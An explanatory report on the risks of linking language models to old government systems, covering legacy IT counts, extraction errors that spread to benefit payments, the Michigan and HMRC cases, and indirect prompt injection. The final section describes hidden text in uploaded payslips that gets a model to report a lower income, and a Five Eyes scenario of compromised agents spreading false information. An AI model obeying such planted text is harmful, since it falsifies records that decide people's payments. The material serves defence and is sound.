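# Safety risks of adding AI to old, interconnected government software

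## Old government systems and the ways AI enters them

Governments pay benefits, collect taxes and keep health records on computer systems, many of them decades old. Public agencies are now connecting artificial intelligence (AI) models to these systems. Most are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agencies use them to summarise case files, draft letters, pull figures from application forms and sometimes change records directly.

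The safety risks come largely from combining a language model, whose output varies and is sometimes wrong, with an old government system that is often hard to change, thinly documented and connected to many others. Errors can spread from one system to the next. Documents submitted by the public can contain hidden instructions for the model, and the model can inherit far more access than its task needs. The supplier can change the model after the agency has approved it, and an attacker can reach the agency through that supplier or the supplier's own suppliers. When a decision is wrong, it can be hard to establish who was responsible.

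A *legacy system* is software still in use that is out of support, hard or impossible to update, or riskier than its owner accepts. A *software estate* is all the systems an organisation runs, together with the interfaces, accounts and files that connect them. An agency can understand each of its systems well without understanding its estate, because often nobody is responsible for the connections.

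### What makes a system "legacy"

A system's age is a poor test of whether it is legacy. A forty-year-old payroll program may run on supported hardware under staff who understand it, while a five-year-old product can suddenly lose its supplier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) therefore counted a UK system as legacy if it was an end-of-life product, out of support from its supplier, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective, or otherwise above the acceptable level of risk. Computer Weekly's *Questions over size of government's legacy IT estate pose AI adoption issues* (2025) reports a different usage. Jason Liggins, who runs Crown Hosting Data Centres, a joint venture that houses public bodies' servers, told a House of Commons committee in October 2025 that government treats everything outside the public cloud as legacy,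 however new it is.

Government guidance of 17 August 2026, the *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, replaces the earlier wording and rules out both age and hosting as tests. It defines legacy IT as systems whose continued use creates "a persistent, unacceptable burden or risk" and which their owners can no longer support or secure effectively or economically. A system counts as legacy if any one of seven criteria applies: software or hardware past its support date, lapsed contracts, too few people with the skills to run the system, failure to meet users' or business needs, unsuitable hardware, exploitable security weaknesses, or reliance on another system that is itself legacy. On a plain reading of the last criterion, an AI tool that an agency bought last month could count as legacy if it cannot work without a legacy mainframe from the 1980s.

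The UK's existing counts, however, rest on an older scoring method, which the *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework* sets out. Departments score each system from 1 to 6 on seven criteria of likelihood, such as expired contracts and known vulnerabilities, looking three years ahead. They also score it from 1 to 5 on six criteria of impact, such as cost and harm to national security. A 3 on any likelihood criterion makes the system legacy. For the overall risk, the assessor averages the mean and the maximum of the likelihood scores, does the same for the impact scores, and multiplies the two results:

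risk = (mean likelihood + highest likelihood) / 2 × (mean impact + highest impact) / 2

The highest possible risk score is 30, and a system that scores 16 or above is "red-rated", which gives it priority for repair or replacement. The guidance uses the example of a fictional personnel system with likelihood scores of 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 and impact scores of 5, 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4. Its overall likelihood is 5.71, its impact is 4.67 and its risk is 26.67.

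Using the maximum score alongside the mean only partly prevents good scores from hiding a bad one. A system that scores 6 for known security holes, 5 for one kind of impact and 1 on everything else gets about 12.9 overall, which makes it legacy but not red-rated. The method also has no criterion for how far a fault would spread through a system's links to other systems, which matters for any new connection. The one impact criterion that concerns other systems measures how much those links get in the way of improving the system.

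### How many legacy systems there are

UK government departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits central government. Sixty-three were red-rated, and 120 had no fully funded plan for repair. Since 2023, independent reviewers have checked departments' most important systems under a government security review called GovAssure, but officials left legacy systems out because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. The centre of government therefore has no detailed picture of how vulnerable these systems are to attack, or of whether departments have reduced the risk, for instance by isolating them from the rest of the network. An agency that connects an AI tool to a legacy system makes that system less isolated, usually without an independent assessment of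 how vulnerable it already was.

By January 2025, 28 public organisations had identified 319 legacy systems, about a quarter of them red-rated, according to Civil Service World's report on a parliamentary inquiry, *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The rise from 228 in the earlier count does not necessarily mean that systems decayed, since officials were also extending the count to more organisations.

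The figure ministers quote most is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's estimate that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024. It is an average of survey answers that ranged from 10% to 60%, and around 15% of respondents could not estimate their share. The department's review is also inconsistent about the trend. In one place the legacy share rises from 26% to 28% in a year, and in another the number of legacy systems rises by 26%. It is safer to treat 28% as a rough order of magnitude. In June 2026 the minister Ian Murray still gave "at least 28%" in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2026) reproduces.

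Officials and their critics disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs in March 2025 that the government's understanding covered "the vast majority" of systems but not all of them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government under-prepared for catastrophic cyber attack, hears PAC*. A colleague at the hearing pointed out that drawing up a full list takes money and staff time. Later letters from the technology department make Little's assurance hard to accept in full. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) quotes and summarises a February 2026 letter in which the department's most senior official, Emran Mian, explained that the data came from a 2024 exercise that nobody had updated during 2025, that some organisations had not replied, and that the figures left out the Ministry of Defence. The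 exercise also excluded the health service, the police and local councils, according to the website's summary of a second letter, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

The Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for UK departments, has delayed its new approach to collecting better figures on legacy systems from June to autumn 2026. In October the government promised an action plan, by the end of the year, for a taskforce on legacy systems, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Any count under the new definition will be hard to compare with the old ones. The older method counted a system as legacy if it had a medium chance of losing support within three years. The new definition puts systems that will become legacy within twelve months in a separate category, "action-required",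 which should lower the total, but its criterion about reliance on other legacy systems should raise it.

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies spend about 80% of that on operating and maintaining existing systems, many of them legacy systems, which GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) defines as "outdated or obsolete". In 2019 GAO analysed 65 legacy systems and picked the ten most critical to modernise. Six years later, FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* reported that agencies had finished three. The remaining seven were between 23 and 59 years old. Eight systems in the newer audit used legacy programming languages, among them COBOL, a business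 language that dates from around 1960, and assembly code, which spells out a processor's instructions one at a time. Some had known security holes that agencies cannot close without replacing the system. GAO did not name the systems, because of their sensitivity.

State governments may be in a similar position. Washington State's central technology agency estimates that 40% to 60% of the state's applications could count as legacy, according to the Washington State Auditor's Office.

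### How the systems connect

The connections between systems are easiest to follow in a single office, such as a hypothetical benefits office that receives 200,000 applications a year. It pays claimants from a mainframe installed in the 1980s, a large central computer that handles high volumes of routine transactions. Its caseworkers record and decide claims in a newer case system. Application forms, payslips and letters are kept in a shared document store.

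The case system and the mainframe do not exchange data during the day. Every evening a program in the case system writes a *batch file*, a long text file in which each line stands for one claimant and each value has a fixed position. For example, the first ten characters might hold a reference number, followed by an amount and a date. Overnight the mainframe processes the file line by line, updates its own records and issues payments. Checks at this stage usually cover format, so the mainframe will reject a line with letters where the amount should be but accept a wrong amount made of digits. No one looks at the individual lines, and a payment may go out before anyone spots a mistake.

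To deliver the file, the program logs in with a *service account*, which belongs to software instead of a person. In old systems, several programs often share one account, because creating new ones is slow or because nobody is sure which programs would stop working if an administrator changed the password. A shared account tends to gain access rights over the years, since each new program needs a few more. The logs then show that the account changed a record, but not which program did it or on whose behalf.

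Some old systems cannot send or receive files in a usable form. Programmers get around this with *screen-scraping*, in which a program logs in as a clerk would, reads characters from fixed positions on the screen, and types into the fields. If someone moves a field down by one line, the program may keep running and collect the wrong value.

Some interfaces have users that nobody has listed. Years ago, for example, another agency might have asked the benefits office for a weekly extract of claimants' addresses. The people who set it up have left, but the extract still runs, and the office will learn who depends on it only when it changes the format. Poor record-keeping of this kind is common. The National Audit Office reported that when reviewers examined departments' critical systems for GovAssure, asset management (knowing what equipment and software an organisation has) was among the controls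 at a low level of maturity.

Many public bodies have no standard way to connect their systems, so they build a separate link between each pair that has to exchange data, an approach called point-to-point integration. The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems have 45 possible links, and fifty have 1,225. No public body uses every possible link, but this growth explains why a complete map takes a lot of work to draw and quickly goes out of date.

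The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes two ways in which UK government bodies move data between newer and older systems. The tax authority, HMRC, needs additional software before its COBOL systems can share data through modern interfaces. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers must then retype the details into several separate legacy systems. Retyping is slow and expensive, so it is an obvious job for AI. However, caseworkers may also notice errors as they type, such as a weekly income of £30,000 that is probably a yearly one, although the job was not designed as a check on the data.

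### Language models, prompts, retrieval and agents

An *AI component* is a model, or a product feature built on one, that works as part of a larger system. In government the model is now usually a *large language model* (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything it has been given. LLMs differ from most office software in two ways. The same input can lead to different output, because the software around the model usually picks each next piece with some randomness. An answer can also be fluent and correctly formatted whether or not it is true, so a caseworker can tell little about its accuracy from how it looks.

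The *prompt* is everything that goes into the model for one answer. When a caseworker asks about a claim, the prompt might contain the agency's standing instructions, the question, and the text of the claimant's documents. The model receives all of these as one continuous text.

A model's training data does not include last week's applications, so developers add *retrieval*. Ordinary search software finds relevant passages in a document store and copies them into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The information the model can include therefore depends heavily on which documents the search software has permission to open.

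An *agent* is an LLM connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending mail or changing records. The model itself only produces text. When that text follows an agreed format, such as the name of a tool followed by a claim number and a new address, an ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt. The model then produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. The actions available to an agent depend on its tools and the account they run under, so the same model can be harmless in one office and able to redirect payments in another.

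### Four ways in

In a 2025 survey by NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, 82% of 51 state and territorial officers reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. The officers also ranked AI as their top policy and technology priority for 2026. The 82% is a share of officers, about 42 people, not of employees. It also combines uses with very different safety risks, such as tidying an email and writing to a case system.

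The UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee described outdated systems as a "major challenge" to bringing AI into government, Computer Weekly reported in October 2025. That is surely right for large, planned projects, but AI can also enter an agency in other ways, some of which do not require the old systems to be improved first.

The most familiar way AI enters these systems is through an assistant in the office suite that staff already use. Staff typically use it to summarise documents, answer emails, write code and manage schedules. It generally works with the permissions of the logged-in employee, so it can retrieve anything that employee could open, including old folders that someone forgot to restrict. The assistant has no link to the mainframe, but its output still gets there whenever a caseworker copies a figure from a summary into the case system, and the record will not show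 where the figure came from.

AI also enters when a vendor switches on a feature in a product the agency already owns, such as a "suggest a reply" button in helpdesk software or urgency ranking in a case system. Because the agency is buying nothing new, it may never hold the purchase review that would normally raise questions about testing and data. Such a change could reach many British councils at once, since a few suppliers provide the common systems for children's social care and elections. Councils and other public bodies are also poorly placed to monitor their suppliers' performance. Only 28% of respondents to the survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought their organisation had enough internal capability to do so.

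Agencies adopt document-processing tools more deliberately, to handle large volumes of paper. The UK's driver licensing agency handles about 45,000 letters a day, and the environment department runs more than 500 services on paper forms. An agency commissions a tool that turns a scanned letter or form into structured data, such as a name, date or amount. It can choose the model, write the prompt and test the results before launch, so it has more control than it does over a vendor's new feature. But the output goes straight into database fields that other systems treat as fact. Readers can recognize an email summary as an account of a document, but a number in a database looks the same whether a person or a tool entered it.

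The route with the widest reach is an agent with its own credentials, meaning an account and a password or digital key. It can work at night with no employee at the screen, and in principle it can use an old system that has no modern interface, as a screen-scraper does. A careful agency would give the agent a new account with narrow rights. Where the old system makes that difficult, it is easier to give the agent an existing service account, with all the rights that account has accumulated. Help Net Security reported a warning from researchers at the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, that generative AI tools often have "privileged access to systems and data", which makes them attractive to attackers.

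The invented benefits office has commissioned a document-processing tool. For each application, the tool fetches the form and supporting papers from the shared document store, places their text in a prompt, and returns a summary and proposed values for 12 fields in the case system, including household size and monthly income. A caseworker sees both, can correct them, and approves or refuses the claim. The approved values go into that evening's batch file, which the mainframe uses to make payments overnight. At 200,000 applications a year, the tool fills in 2.4 million fields, or about 9,600 each working day. The batch file has no column showing whether a person entered a value or the model proposed it.

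## How ordinary AI errors spread through connected systems

An AI component can put a wrong value into a government record even when no one has attacked it. Staff who find the error months later first have to work out what caused it, because different failures need different repairs.

### Wrong outputs, faulty connections and attacks

Suppose a claimant's payslip shows monthly pay of £1,250, but the mainframe holds £125. The model may have misread the payslip and dropped the final zero (a *wrong model output*). The model may instead have returned 1,250 correctly, but the program that writes the batch file placed the amount one position too far to the right, so the last digit fell outside the field (a *connection fault*). Or someone may have hidden text in the payslip file that led the model to report a lower figure (an *attack*).

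The stored value is the same whether the cause is a model error, a connection fault or an attack. Staff need the payslip, the model's original output and the batch file to tell these causes apart, so they cannot do it if the office keeps only the final value. A better model would produce fewer wrong outputs but would not fix a misplaced column. A connection fault usually affects every case of the same shape, which in this example means every four-digit income, so once staff find it they can correct the cases in bulk. In an attack, someone chooses the case and the value, so the error rate on ordinary cases is a poor guide to the damage.

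Testing the model alone will miss faults in its connections to other systems. GAO's framework for AI in federal agencies, which Harris (2025) summarised for Congress in *Veterans Affairs*, therefore asks agencies to assess each component against its own objective and then assess whether the components work together.

### Why old software lets a wrong value through

The mainframe checks a value's format but not whether the value is correct, and language models are very good at producing the right format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a required output format, then checked the format and every value. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, met the required format 99.3% of the time, but it got 79.8% of the values exactly right and 46.9% of the responses entirely right. Accuracy was lower on text taken from scanned pages,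 where the best model got 67.2% of values right, compared with 83.0% for the best model on ordinary text.

These tasks were harder than reading a benefits form. Many required the model to combine several passages, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. "United States" also counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American". But the gap between valid form and correct content appears in other tests too. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on long documents. For one of the five document types, 90% of the outputs were valid in form, but only 12.5% of the fields passed the check on content.

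Ferguson and colleagues also distinguish *omission*, in which a model leaves out a value that is in the document, from *hallucination*, in which it supplies a value that is not. An old fixed-position file may have no way to record that a value was not found. If the program that writes the file fills an empty income field with zeros, the mainframe will pay the claimant as if they had no income.

The benefits office could add a plausibility check that stops any monthly income above, say, £20,000. The check would catch £125,000 but not £125, which is a possible income for someone who works a few hours a week.

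### Hidden technical debt

*Technical debt*, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, is the extra work that software engineers face later when they take shortcuts to move quickly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued that systems built on machine learning accumulate a kind of debt that is hard to see because it lies in the links between components, not in any one piece of code. The paper draws on experience at Google and does not include measurements. It predates LLM products by several years and mostly concerns models that a team trains on its own data, but three of its ideas also apply well to LLM products.

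The best-known problem is that *changing anything changes everything*. A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter how the model uses all the others. In the benefits office, the model produces all 12 fields from one prompt. If a developer rewrites the instruction about household size, the income values may change too, including on forms the model used to read correctly, so testing only the household-size field is not enough.

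A *correction cascade* starts when a team leaves a model's error in place and adds a second step to correct it. Suppose the tool copies weekly pay into the monthly income field whenever it reads payslips from one large employer. The office adds a rule that multiplies those amounts by 52/12, so £300 a week becomes £1,300 a month. Later the supplier improves the model so that it makes the conversion itself, but the office's rule still multiplies the result and wrongly records £5,633. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", because nobody can improve one part without harming the whole system.

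*Undeclared consumers* are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. The benefits office already has one hidden user of its data, the agency that receives the weekly extract of addresses. If the tool now reads addresses from application forms, that agency depends on a language model without knowing it.

Sculley and colleagues also warned against storing a prediction as a bare number. They recommended storing it with information about the model that produced it and how other software should use it, which a batch file designed in the 1980s has no room for.

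Work on LLM systems in 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended this list. Aljohani and Do, in *PromptDebt* (2025), searched more than 93,000 files of code that calls language models for comments in which developers admit to a shortcut. Prompts were the most common LLM-specific subject. Such a search finds only the debt that developers notice. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most of this debt goes unnoticed, since a prompt is written in plain English and seems self-explanatory. But it may contain phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, or wording that works with only one version of a model.

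Errors matter more when AI agents can act on them. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) traces the new problem to combining unpredictable output with delegated action, so a wrong value can now lead an agent to send a letter or change a record. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) maps 31 older kinds of AI debt to the forms they might take in agent systems, such as cascading failures and inconsistent memory. The mapping is conceptual, and nobody has yet measured how often these failures occur in government systems.

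### How many cases contain an error

If the tool in the benefits office gets each field right 98% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all 12 fields in a case are right is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.785

Although the tool is 98% accurate for each value, about 43,000 of the 200,000 cases a year, or more than one in five, contain at least one wrong value before a caseworker looks at them.

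An accuracy of 98% is realistic for good forms. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% accuracy in extracting scores from scanned questionnaires about attention disorders. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the government of Bangladesh now uses. On index pages, the model read the record number correctly 95.0% of the time and the full list of plot numbers 90.9% of the time. Multiplying these rates, which assumes independent errors, gives 86.4% of pages fully correct, close to the measured 86.8%.

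People make mistakes too. When four operators typed the index pages by hand, they got every field right on 56 of 60 pages. When they checked the model's drafts instead, they got 59 of 60 right and worked three times as fast. The sample is small, but it shows that the tool is not necessarily worse than retyping, even with 43,000 flawed drafts. To compare the two, the benefits office would need to know how often its caseworkers make mistakes when they type and how many of the tool's errors they catch.

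### Why errors fall on the same applicants

The figure of 43,000 assumes that errors occur independently. At 98% accuracy, 2.4 million fields would contain 48,000 wrong values. The number of affected cases depends on how those errors are distributed. They would affect 48,000 cases if each fell in a different case, but only 4,000 if all 12 fields were wrong in each affected case.

Errors cluster because they depend on the document. Hsu and colleagues' best model was 97.5% accurate at reading one standard memory test but 68.7% accurate at reading a page on which patients draw a clock. *CC-OCR V2* (2026), a test of how well models read real documents, found more omissions and substitutions on crumpled and blurred pages. On less common scripts, some models switched to unrelated English text. In Bangladesh, accuracy varied from village to village because each village's registers share handwriting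 and style.

People who send difficult documents to a benefits office often have similar circumstances, such as several small employers, handwritten letters from a landlord, foreign certificates, or only a phone to photograph their papers. Suppose an AI tool reads fields with 99.5% accuracy for the 90% of applicants who send clean documents, and with 84.5% accuracy for the 10% who send difficult ones. Its average accuracy is still 98%.

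| Applicants | Cases a year | Accuracy per field | Cases with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 180,000 | 99.5% | about 10,500 (6%) |
| Difficult documents | 20,000 | 84.5% | about 17,300 (87%) |
| All | 200,000 | 98% | about 27,900 (14%) |

When errors cluster among applicants with difficult documents, the number of flawed cases falls from 43,000 to about 28,000, which a summary report would show as an improvement. But those applicants are about 15 times as likely as others to have an error on file. They will probably have errors again at their next renewal, because the same model will process the same kind of document.

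Running a second model and comparing the answers can catch errors, but only if the two models make different mistakes. Sculley and colleagues noted that combining models often works because their errors are uncorrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs' errors are correlated, and more strongly so among accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

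Comparing the outputs of two models can still help staff decide which pages to check. Hsu and colleagues ran two models on the memory tests, accepted a page when both gave identical results, and sent the rest to staff. Accuracy rose from 88% to 97.5%, with 63.8% less manual work than checking every page. If staff resolved every disagreement correctly, the remaining errors were on pages where both models made the same mistake, so those pages were never sent for review.

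A model's own uncertainty can also help decide how closely to check its output. Munim and colleagues sent a page to a quick check only if the model had assigned at least 99% probability to every piece of every value. About 53% of index pages qualified, and 99.3% of those were fully correct. In 5 of the 15 test villages, however, fewer than 99% of the qualifying pages were fully correct, and the researchers advise starting each new village with a stricter threshold.

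### One wrong income, from form to debt

A claimant in the benefits office earns £300 a week, or £1,300 a month. The tool reads the £300 correctly but enters it as her monthly income. The caseworker sees a plausible number and approves it. That evening it goes into the batch file, and overnight the mainframe uses it to calculate her benefit. If the benefit falls by 50p for each extra pound of income, she receives £500 a month too much.

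Once a month the mainframe also sends a file of claimants' incomes to the local council, which uses it to calculate their help with rent. The council now overpays her as well. Its staff may assume her income is correct because it matches in both systems, although one figure is a copy of the other.

Eight months later, a comparison with tax records shows the higher income. A debt program calculates an overpayment of £4,000 and starts deducting it from her payments. The record doesn't show that a model proposed the £300 figure, so she appears to have understated her earnings.

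| Where the wrong value is | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| On the caseworker's screen | Compare the figure with the payslip and retype it |
| In the case system, before evening | Edit one field, since no other system has the value yet |
| In the mainframe, after the overnight run | Send a correcting line the next night; a payment may already have gone out |
| In the claimant's bank account | Decide formally that there was an overpayment, notify her and agree repayment |
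| In the debt program | Cancel or recalculate the debt, and refund deductions and any penalty |
| At the council | Tell the council, which must find and reopen its own decisions |

The error is easy to correct for less than a day. After that, correcting it in one system does not undo what other systems have done with the old value. When the benefits office later changes £300 to £1,300, the council's next file shows the higher income only from that month on, so the correction looks like a pay rise. The council will not learn that its earlier payments were wrong unless someone tells it.

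If a claimant's income is recorded too high, she receives too little money and the agency has no debt to collect. The error may last until she questions the amount herself.

### When agents act on each other's errors

The benefits office has one model and a person who approves its output. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) described what could happen in a system with several agents and weaker checks. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, calls this a *structural risk* because it comes from how the parts connect.

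In one scenario, separate agents plan the work, retrieve information and carry out actions, and they delegate tasks to each other without strong checks. A small flaw in the software that coordinates them makes them plan repeatedly and delegate vague tasks. Messages and tool calls multiply until the system runs short of resources and parts of it fail. Some agents then produce made-up output that other agents accept as true. In this state, one agent selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions into the system and compromises a second agent. The second agent uses the trust between agents to spread false information and reach sensitive data.

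The scenario is hypothetical, and the agencies do not estimate how likely it is. It is useful because it shows how an ordinary fault, with no attacker involved, can cause confusion that then creates an opening for an attack. An investigator who found the malicious tool and stopped there would leave the original flaw in place.

The agencies recommend isolation between agents, human approval, and the ability to reverse actions and return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. Restoring an earlier version stops new errors but does not recover money the mainframe has already paid or correct records in another agency.

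### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The best-documented case of errors spreading this way involved software that followed fixed rules, not a language model. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. MiDAS cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. The agency called its rules logic trees.

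The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how MiDAS made fraud findings and collected money. When wages reported by an employer did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, which had to be answered within 10 days online or 14 by post. It treated a failure to respond as deliberate fraud. It did the same with certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant also indicated that any false statement was unintentional. MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, MiDAS intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from wages.

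One of several faults in this process was that the agency took the wages employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the weeks on benefits. This averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one part of the later review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

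Other faults lay in the connections between systems. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of Detroit Free Press reporting, cites appeal rulings and consultants' reports suggesting that records were lost or damaged during transfer from the old mainframe. MiDAS also could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate filing system. One judge reversed a fraud finding because the claimant had faxed in a form that MiDAS never processed.

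The error rate depends on which cases are counted. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings checked so far were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which cover 62,784 cases that claimants had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also involved an investigator. Even with an investigator involved, many findings were wrong, probably in part because staff applied the same logic trees.

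In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, claimants had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. The mistake in those cases was the fraud accusation and the penalty, which could be far larger than the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty. The state took almost $6,000 from another, Kristen Mendyk, through her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk had moved, and said she learned of the findings only when she tried to claim benefits again in 2017.

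Undoing the damage took about ten years. An agency representative conceded at a hearing in April 2014 that one fraud finding was wrong, but the automatic findings continued until August 2015. The review ended in August 2017 with more than $20.8 million in refunds due. A class action over the seizure of wages and tax refunds went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and a 2019 ruling limited it to people whose money the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, 2024, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*). About 3,000 people share it (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

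A recent British case went better because officials reacted sooner. In August 2025, after a pilot the year before, HMRC scaled up a scheme that used Home Office travel data to find people who claimed Child Benefit after leaving the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data recorded intended journeys, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a UK job, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that check for the full rollout because it was too complicated for its temporary staff. It also suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry.

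Here too, the errors clustered among particular people: those who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border, appeared never to have returned. Of 23,794 enquiries, 59% ended with HMRC confirming the claimant was eligible or removing the case after a payroll check. The National Audit Office found that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, brought back a simpler payroll check and restored some payments automatically. By the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries into claimants who turned out to be eligible.

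## Instructions hidden in documents

The benefits office asks the public for documents and passes them to its model, so anyone who applies can give the model text to read. An *indirect prompt injection* is text placed in a document, email or web page that a model later reads and treats as an instruction. In a *direct* injection, the attacker types to the model, for instance to make a council's chatbot break its rules. Indirect injection matters more for old government systems because the attacker needs neither an account nor direct access to the model. Officials at NIST, the US standards institute, call indirect injection *agent hijacking* when the target is an agent.

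### From the upload to the prompt

Suppose a claimant uploads a payslip as a PDF file. The office's tool handles it in four steps:

1. The website saves the file in the shared document store, beside the application form and the claimant's other papers.
2. A program extracts the text from each file. A PDF can contain text that nobody sees on the screen, such as white letters on a white background, letters too small to read, or a comment in the file's properties. An extraction program may copy this text along with the rest.
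3. Another program places the extracted text in the prompt, after the office's standing instructions.
4. The model receives the instructions and the documents as a single text and produces its summary and proposed values.

The attack succeeds at the fourth step if the model acts on a sentence in the payslip as if it came from the office. The sentence might be an instruction to report a lower income or to mark a missing document as received. The attacker has not broken into any system, and a virus scanner would probably find nothing because the file contains only text. A caseworker who opens the file sees an ordinary payslip.

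Attackers do not have to hide the text, because a caseworker who reads only the summary of a nine-page letter will miss a sentence on page seven. The attacker may not be the claimant, since an employer, a landlord or a paid form-filling service may have prepared the file.

The term *prompt injection* dates from 2022. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formally distinguishing direct from indirect attacks in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Early attackers used prompt injection to discover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's new Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses,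 ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on LLMs.

### Why the flaw may never go away

The warning in The Record's headline came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In December 2025 one of its technical directors, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that developers may never fully fix the problem. (GCHQ does not publish most of its staff's surnames.)

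His argument starts from databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page looks up claims by surname, and a careless program builds the SQL command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change what the command does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Developers can prevent this *SQL injection* completely with a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database engine treats whatever is in the slot only as a surname. This works because databases process commands and data in different ways, which is his first premise.

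The second premise is that no such difference exists in an LLM. The model only predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and it does so from a single sequence that contains both the office's instructions and the claimant's letter.

The third premise concerns the defences researchers have proposed, which try to detect attacks, train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data, or mark which text is data. David C thinks these defences can make an attack less likely but cannot rule it out, because they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

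He concludes that there is "a good chance" that developers will never deal with prompt injection as thoroughly as they can with SQL injection. He suggests thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that a user tricks into using rights the user lacks on the user's behalf. Security teams should therefore plan for some attacks to succeed, and use ordinary code to limit what the system can do when that happens. If an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be unsuitable for the task.

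Parameterised queries are a complete remedy for SQL injection, but they did not protect databases quickly. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after years of data leaks. Parameterised queries also protect only the command and don't check the data, so a benefits office's database will still store a false income. Similarly, an AI model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have to decide which of two conflicting incomes to report.

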